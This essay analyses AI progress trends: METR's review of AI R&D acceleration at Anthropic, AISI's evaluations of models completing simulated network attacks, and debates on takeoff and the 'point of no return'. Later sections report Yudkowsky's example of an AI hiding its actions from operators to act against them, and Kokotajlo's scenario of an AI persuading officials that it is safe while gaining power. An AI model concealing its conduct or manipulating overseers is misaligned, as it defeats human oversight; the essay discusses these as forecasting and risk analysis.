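On the MATH test, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, so with a fixed budget per question, the improvement was 6 points rather than 34. But crediting training with only those 6 points understates what it achieved, because the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning makes the longer reasoning useful.

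He also argues that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for inference. On OpenAI's graph, a hundredfold increase in training compute raised o1's accuracy from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the slope for inference, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take about 10,000 (100²) times as much training compute. Epoch AI replies that the graph has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that better algorithms can more than double the training slope. If the slope doubled, the training compute needed would fall from 10,000 times as much to 100 times.

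Epoch AI also expects the high cost of inference to be temporary. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell less, to about a third of what it had been. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, though benchmarks may overstate the ability of smaller, cheaper models. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in one and a half to two years, and users who couldn't afford the first reasoning models would gradually get the same ability as prices fell.

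## Is AI's help with AI research bending the curve?

Anthropic tracks its models' progress with the AECI, its own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and covers models it hasn't released. AECI scores had risen in nearly a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, scored well above the trend. This made people ask whether AI had begun to speed up AI research.

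To estimate the change, Anthropic fitted one line to the models before a chosen point and another to those after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second ratio is so large because it depends on only two months of progress. Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points more than Opus 4.6. If that gain took two months, the rate is 48 points a year, but if it took six, the rate is 16, almost exactly what it was before.

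Mythos Preview is better described as a small jump. In the system card for its next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend rising 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only one point above the same trend. This suggests that Anthropic's research as a whole had not yet sped up much, though Mythos Preview had little time to help with it. Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's gain to human research but gave no details. Mythos also belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus.

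The jump mostly disappears on the public ECI. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Mythos Preview was about on trend, although at least one older score on his graph didn't match the published one. The two indices can give different results because they contain different tests. Anthropic may train its models more heavily for the skills its internal tests measure, which would inflate the AECI. But those tests may still be hard enough to detect a gain that can't be seen on the public ones.

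They also have different trends to compare a new model with. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 150 and a rival's scores 156, and both companies have been gaining 15 points a year. Two months later, Anthropic releases a model that scores 158. This is 5.5 points above Anthropic's trend, a jump of more than four months' progress, but half a point below the trend for the best model from any company.

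### METR's investigation

Anthropic later let METR examine its internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what its researchers could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. The researchers also interviewed about 15 key staff.

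METR found that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier rate was about 15.5 points a year, so a forecast extending that trend from October 2025 would have been about 14 points too low a year later. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

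The estimate depends on the choice of method more than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any break in the trend.

Much of the new evidence comes from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

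Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe two ways METR may have overstated the acceleration. The acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than the scores suggest. If the true earlier rate was 20 points a year instead of 15.5, the current pace is only about 1.5 times the earlier one.

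### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, other causes supply the remaining 0.18. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

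Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, those using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts even a fourfold gain, if that means AI is worth as much as every technical employee working four times as fast at everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in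 productivity.

Even a large gain in individual productivity may not speed up progress much, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that fourfold productivity would make progress 1.75 times as fast, while Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take fortyfold productivity. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, the staff's twelvefold figure implies 2.7 times the pace on Greenblatt's estimate and 1.6 times on Anthropic's. METR's figure of "around twice" lies between these, so the polls are compatible with it.

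Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help others go faster. He also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

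The difference between public and private versions has already mattered once. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

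### Other explanations

Forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried other fits to METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raised the ratio to 1.69. A delay makes sense because training takes time and researchers must learn to use a new tool. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast.

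Hiring may also have contributed. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. But Anthropic was already hiring quickly before October 2025, so this explains a faster pace only if hiring sped up too or the new staff were unusually good.

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic got the speed-up from reasoning models later than OpenAI did, and that its recent acceleration is a delayed version of the frontier's 2024 trend break. METR's estimate is lower when it includes all developers, which supports this view. So does the public ECI, which has recently risen by about 19 points a year, only about 1.2 times the pace after the 2024 break.

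Catching up can make one company look much faster than its industry. If the industry's best score rises 15 points a year and a company 6 points behind catches up within a year, that company gains 21 points, or 1.4 times as much. To gain 29 points, it would have to start 14 behind. Anthropic and OpenAI released models with almost identical ECI scores in February 2026, so little catching up remained after that. Catching up may explain the first months of the acceleration, but it poorly explains why unreleased models kept the AECI climbing steeply into the autumn.

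Increased spending is another possible explanation for the acceleration. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, since developers can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. It also doesn't rule out AI's help, because some of the spending may go toward running AI agents.

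### Short tasks inside the laboratories

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks are a poor guide to real research. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models complete tasks for their own staff without human help. From these data, he estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. A common rule of thumb, that the time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, gives horizons 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

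METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If that explains a tenfold difference at OpenAI, a 3.3-fold gap remains, or about seven months of progress if horizons double every four months. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate.

More importantly, the gap seems to be widening. In an earlier essay, Naam used OpenAI's data from January to July 2026 to estimate an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes, both for the whole period and for July alone. If the ECI rose 16 points a year, then by the rule of thumb the horizon should have more than tripled over those seven months, and July's should have been nearly twice the average. Newer OpenAI data, which use a revised method, also show much slower growth from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

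But researchers choose which tasks to give the models, and may choose harder ones as the models improve. If those tasks take a person the same amount of time, the success rate could stay flat even though the models are better. AI also doesn't need to work alone to speed up research, which could be moving twice as fast even if the models still can't be left alone for an hour. METR's interviewees said the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. Naam himself notes that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of Anthropic's research tasks but completes none autonomously.

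METR has also been trying to improve its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present METR's evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research, and warn that these skills are getting harder to measure. The rapid improvement they found is compatible with every explanation above, since progress was already rapid before the acceleration began.

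### Could the feedback sustain itself?

METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Naam argued in an earlier essay that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop's strength is the *k* of the nuclear pile, that puts *k* at 0.1 to 0.2. METR's guess implies a higher *k* of nearly 0.4, with AI's extra help taking Anthropic from about 1.2 times its old pace to 1.9 times, a multiplier of 1.6. The true value could be higher still, because each improvement takes time to have its full effect.

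*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating if computing hardware and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. In the model, this happens only if AI improves fast enough in both capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and efficiency (the amount of research it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, developers must spread the same computing power over more tasks, so they have no more AI labour than before.

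For each of the two, Tadepalli calculates a return, which must be above 1 because new ideas get harder to find. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of researchers at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so

efficiency return = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of accumulated research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep going.

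The margin is larger for capability. Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's collection to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. One doubling would cut people's share of the work from 10% to 4%, for example. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from more training compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

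The inputs are all uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are noisy and describe past AI development. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency grows. Progress became self-sustaining in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and for experiments, and either shortage could stop the process.

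In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can become self-sustaining without a jump or, at first, a visible trend break. With a return of 1.07, each doubling of accumulated research eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.07, an increase of about 5%. The AECI is far too noisy to show a change that small.

### What each explanation predicts

The best reading of the AECI is that it shows a jump of about five months at Mythos Preview and a trend break at Anthropic around the same time. The break is likely but not certain, because the estimate depends heavily on the method. Evidence of a new break across the whole frontier is weaker, and the data do not yet show that AI's help is continuously accelerating progress. The explanations differ more in what they imply about future progress.

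| Explanation | Anthropic's AECI | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| A feedback loop is starting | Rises faster than 29 points a year and keeps steepening | Other developers speed up once they have similar models |
| One jump at Mythos and a moderate change of slope | Rises about 25 points a year until the next larger class of model | Another jump when that class arrives |
| Anthropic was catching up | Slows to the industry's pace | The best score from any company stays on its earlier trend |
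| Benchmarks overstate progress in real research | Could keep rising quickly | Models still need frequent human help with tasks of an hour or more |

Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that adds a timeline to the first explanation. Todd projects that if Anthropic's automation figures continue their current trend, Claude will lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

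The first two explanations will be hard to tell apart in the near term. After six months, slopes of 29 and 25 points a year lead to scores only two points apart. That is barely more than the gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points between what dprkay takes to be earlier and later versions of the same underlying model. Only a slope that keeps steepening would clearly favour a feedback loop.

A deliberate slowdown could also invalidate the test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If the companies do slow down, a flatter AECI won't be evidence that the feedback was weak.

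## Can smooth progress have sudden effects in the world?

AI can change the world abruptly even without a feedback loop, because many of its uses have a minimum standard. Even if capability improves steadily, most of the effect can come when a system meets that standard. An AI that costs slightly more than a worker replaces nobody, but after a small price cut it may replace thousands of people. An AI that needs constant supervision saves little of the supervisor's time. A cyberattack that stops one step short of a company's database doesn't steal the data, and a proof with a gap doesn't establish the theorem.

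In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave a more alarming example. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would behave well, because its operators would otherwise catch it. An AI that came only two hours later but could hide everything might act against them, even though a graph of the two systems' ability to hide their actions would show an ordinary small step.

### When AI becomes cheaper than people

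Suppose AI can do a certain office task for $1,000, including the cost of checking the result, and that this cost falls fivefold a year. (That is the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of how fast the price of a given level of ability falls.) Paying a person to do the task costs $50 to $200, depending on the company, and each company switches as soon as AI is cheaper than its own staff. No company switches in the first year, because AI's cost takes 12 months to reach $200. It reaches $50 after about 22 months, so adoption goes from none to all in about ten months.

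Now suppose that the tasks vary much more, and people do them for anything from 10 cents to $1,000. AI's cost falls exactly as before, but the last company switches nearly six years after the first. In general,

years from first switch to last = log(highest human cost ÷ lowest human cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in AI's cost)

where a fivefold fall counts as 5.

| Highest human cost ÷ lowest | AI's cost halves each year | Falls fivefold | Falls tenfold |
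|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 13.3 years | 5.7 years | 4 years |

How abruptly AI is adopted depends on how widely the thresholds for adoption are spread compared with the pace at which AI passes them. Most people in a single occupation earn similar wages for similar work, so an occupation could change within a year, while the economy as a whole took a decade. AI's starting cost affects only when adoption begins.

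Tasks that would otherwise switch to AI at different times can switch together if the same obstacle holds them back. In the $50 to $200 example, suppose $60 of the original cost pays a person to check the result, and this part stays at $60 while checking is needed. After three years, the rest of the cost has fallen from $940 to about $7.50, for a total of about $67.50. If human costs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 78% of the work has switched by then. If AI now becomes reliable enough for companies to stop checking it, the total drops to about $7.50 and the other 22% switches at once.

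How reliable a system must be to be useful depends on where it is used. In a follow-up conversation with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines, Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". He added that such cars would work well in a new, fenced-off city with no other traffic, but he didn't think anybody would be allowed to build such a city. Christiano replied that GPT-3's lack of intelligence mattered much more than its failure to cover every case. If he was right, people would buy smarter models long before those models could handle every case.

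### A network attack from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts.

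The average number of steps per run rose by little more than a third, but completed attacks went from none to three. The three full runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6's average. This suggests that a few hard steps stopped most runs, and that a model that got past them could often complete the attack. Some runs may also have stopped because they used up their budget of 100 million tokens.

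Progress on the same attack looks more gradual on a finer scale. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each. Opus 4.6 had already completed half the steps, so evaluators had some warning before any model finished the attack.

By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times, up from two in the earlier results described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

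A threshold doesn't explain all of this, because progress on shorter cyber tasks had sped up too. In February, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break from it or the start of a faster trend. AISI also couldn't measure how far above the trend they were, because only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

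AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a well-secured company network with no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, in results AISI published on 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months preparing the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

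A pass-or-fail result can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. Once a model can complete an attack, though, its cost becomes easy to follow. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 and 15.4 hours. (The Jakarta Post's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, just over five hours, may refer to its fastest run.)

These attacks were easier than real ones in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many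 real ones.

Organisations therefore have different thresholds, as companies do in the cost example. AI could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network by April and on a hardened but unmonitored one by December. Networks with good security teams may resist attacks for longer. Each victim would experience the change as sudden, while the total damage might grow over several years. But if many organisations rely on the same flawed software, they could all become vulnerable at once.

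### Proofs and programs

In research mathematics, scores rose even faster. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but not by much. Even if 42% of the original set had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the valid problems.

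Steady progress could produce a rise like this if the scores follow the S-shaped curve behind the ECI. If capability increased at a constant rate over the 14 months, the score would rise from 5% to about 33% in the first third of that time, to 82% in the second, and to 97.6% in the last. More than half of the gain would come in the middle third, which lasts less than five months.

A model can score well on tests without proving new theorems. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts at once, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. At two weeks per paper, one mathematician would need about 28 years to check all 722. Automatic checking removes much of that work,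 so AI may affect mathematics sooner in areas where Lean already covers the basic definitions.

The most famous claim, Patel's statement that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, will also take time to check. OpenAI claimed a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, but the Clay Mathematics Institute couldn't award the prize before late 2028. It requires publication, followed by at least two years in which mathematicians come to accept the solution.

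In software, the share of code written by AI has risen much faster than the number of finished products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

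Anthropic's figure and the study's cover different people, so they aren't directly comparable. But the study's own numbers make sense if coding is only part of the job. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and people do everything else at their old speed. Writing code 2.8 times as fast then produces 1.3 times as many releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, until AI also helped with the design, testing and review.

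### What spreads the effect out

Switching to AI also costs money, and how much varies between companies. Suppose a company must spend $50,000 to reorganise its work around AI, wants the money back within a year, and currently pays staff $100 a task. If it does 10,000 tasks a year, reorganising adds $5 to the cost of each, so it switches when AI costs $95 a task. A company with 1,000 tasks a year waits until AI costs $50 a task, which takes about five months longer. One with 400 tasks wouldn't switch even if AI were free, because reorganising would cost it $125 a task.

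Rules and habits add further delays. If some companies adapt immediately and others take up to three years to renegotiate contracts, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, the ten-month transition in the first example would take almost four years. Much of the economy is also far from any threshold. Patel thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He estimates that information technology makes up about 1% of the economy, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small fraction of that.

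These delays apply mainly to lawful uses. A hospital must get approval and train its doctors before it relies on AI, but a criminal who wants to use AI to break into the hospital's network needs neither. The same steady progress could therefore cause sudden harm years before it noticeably raised productivity.

### Why growth may come too late to be a warning

This is a problem for Christiano's test, which looks for a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*, objects that the decisive event may come before output accelerates at all. He calls this event the "point of no return", the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but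 perhaps through different abilities and after different delays.

AI might shift political power before it speeds up the whole economy, and cost is one reason. To speed up the economy, AI must be cheaper than a great many workers, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction to power. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. If that price fell fivefold a year, it would take more than three years to reach $50. The AI could spend that time persuading officials that it was safe and that its critics were paranoid.

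Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output didn't clearly speed up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. His arguments show that the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, though he says they don't show that it will. World output is therefore an unreliable warning sign.

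A natural objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra economic growth should come before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not accelerate until AI had automated 30% of human tasks (an illustrative figure), and that those tasks could easily include enough to cause a catastrophe. This is plausible because economic growth depends on all kinds of work, while an attack or a political takeover needs only certain skills.

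Yudkowsky expects even less warning from world output, which he thinks will grow at about its usual rate until the world ends, because regulation will keep AI out of most industries. Flawless machine translation, for example, wouldn't remove legal barriers to trade and migration. He also considers world output one of the smoothest measures there is, because it adds up so many activities and a bottleneck in one can hold back gains in the others.

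Christiano accepted that some places might refuse to build things, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He listed factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment as areas where AI could bring growth. If just one willing country with 5% of world output doubled its economy in a year, world growth would rise by about five percentage points. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, though he admitted that this might come too late to help. Yudkowsky said that if the spread of AI had clearly caused such growth, it would look like the start of what Christiano predicted.

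Christiano's claim that weaker versions come first also bears on Kokotajlo's objection. Christiano argued that if one system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, another could have done so in a month, years earlier. This is a good reason to expect weaker versions of a dangerous ability, and The Last Ones provides an example. But it doesn't show that those versions would affect output, because an AI that is half as good at persuading officials may add nothing to output.

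Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures have given people a chance to learn and whether many projects are close to the frontier. These conditions are harder to measure than output. He agrees that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than output, since investors can respond to expected profits years before they arrive. But that value might barely move if a government kept its best AI to itself, as in another of his scenarios.

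## Why can steady progress look sudden from outside?

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which surprised some experts but not others. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

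Progress that stays exactly on trend can astonish people who didn't know the trend or hadn't looked for a while, because surprise depends on what a person knew and expected. A jump is a departure from the trend itself, so its size doesn't depend on who is watching, and it may surprise nobody who worked on the system.

### Waiting for the next release

Suppose the best AI gains 15 points a year on some index. If developers release a model every two months, each is 2.5 points better than the last. If they release one every eight months, each is 10 points better. Neither schedule produces a jump, because the formula for a jump subtracts the time that has passed, but the 10-point steps will seem much more dramatic. A user who tries a new model only once every two years will find it 30 points better, however often developers release models.

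This helps explain why GPT-4 seemed like a leap and GPT-5 didn't. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4, released 1,020 days after GPT-3, had 36 times GPT-3's time horizon, and that GPT-5, released 877 days after GPT-4, had 25 times GPT-4's. Horizons therefore doubled about every 197 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about every 189 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But OpenAI released o1 and o3 before GPT-5, which scored only 3 points more than o3 on the ECI. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* calls GPT-4 a step change over GPT-3, and argues that nobody should have expected GPT-5 to be one over OpenAI's recent models.

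Developers also hold finished models back. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, after about seven months of testing and improvement. A constant seven-month delay would move every point on a graph of release dates to the right by the same amount, so the trend would keep its shape. A changing delay is more misleading. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, and over one year it cuts its delay from six months to nothing. The public starts the year with a model that is six months old and ends it with the newest one, so it sees 18 months of progress, or 22.5 points, in 12 months. A graph of release dates would show progress speeding up by half.

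### Models that outsiders don't see

Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). An updated version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models that their developers appear to have used this way. The public usually learns what a model can do around the time it is released, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out.

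Companies may never release some models. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and only four expected a public release. One participant thought a company would use a large model to train the cheaper models it sells. The company would keep the large model private because selling it would be uneconomical and would let rivals train their own models on its answers.

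Secrecy can make a change in the rate of progress look like a one-time jump. Much of the evidence for a steeper slope came from the three unreleased models that METR saw, so anyone who saw only Anthropic's public models could think there had been a single step at Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express, the first of the unreleased models finished training in July 2026, more than three months before METR published its report.

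Secrecy can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a company's private and public models both gain 15 points a year, and the private ones are always 5 points ahead. The company then releases nothing for a year, after which it releases its best private model. The public sees a gain of 20 points when it expected 15, so the new model looks four months ahead of trend. Those four months are the lead the company had been hiding. The year without releases makes the total gain larger, but it doesn't put the model any further ahead of trend.

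### When a product gets people's attention

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, many people had never used a language model. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, and GPT-4 had finished training three months before the launch. The main novelty was a free chatbot that anyone could use in a browser. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes GPT-3.5 as a useful proof of concept but not much more, and suggests that GPT-4 may have been the more significant release for insiders.

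Anyone who started following AI when ChatGPT launched would have overestimated the pace of progress. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could complete tasks that take about 4 minutes, which is three doublings. GPT-4 was released 104 days after ChatGPT, so the length of tasks AI could complete would seem to have doubled every five weeks. Counting from March 2022 instead of ChatGPT's launch gives a doubling every four months. That is still faster than METR's long-run average of 196 days, but GPT-3.5 was below that trend, and the overall increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fits it.

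Investors had a similar shock in January 2025. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day, as traders worried that cheap Chinese models would reduce demand for its chips. But DeepSeek had published its low training costs a month earlier, with V3, the model on which it built R1, so traders were reacting to the attention DeepSeek was getting as well as to the news.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that even V3's costs were "on-trend at best", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. One of his comparisons was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, was better, and cost about a tenth as much to use. That means prices were falling about 6.3-fold a year. BGR quotes Amodei's estimate that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. At that rate of decline, a model of equal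 quality would have become roughly three to five times cheaper over those months.

This calculation is only a rough check, because it applies a trend in the price of using models to the cost of training them. Amodei also runs one of DeepSeek's competitors. He conceded that, unlike before, a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings. People who had assumed Chinese companies were far behind therefore had good reason to be surprised, even if costs were on trend. Amodei told ChinaTalk that many of those who reacted most strongly hadn't been following the technology closely and had missed the earlier steps.

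### How a real acceleration can go unnoticed

The opposite mistake is to see nothing unusual when progress is very fast or speeding up. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) notes that the best time horizon METR had measured rose within a year from 41 minutes with o1 to 2 hours 53 minutes with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while much of the public debate was about whether AI was slowing down. OpenAI reportedly found that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions existing models already answered well enough. The largest gains came in small steps and in coding agents, which most people never use. Despite the article's title, a fourfold increase in a year is only slightly faster than METR's long-run trend, so most people were missing fast progress but only a modest acceleration.

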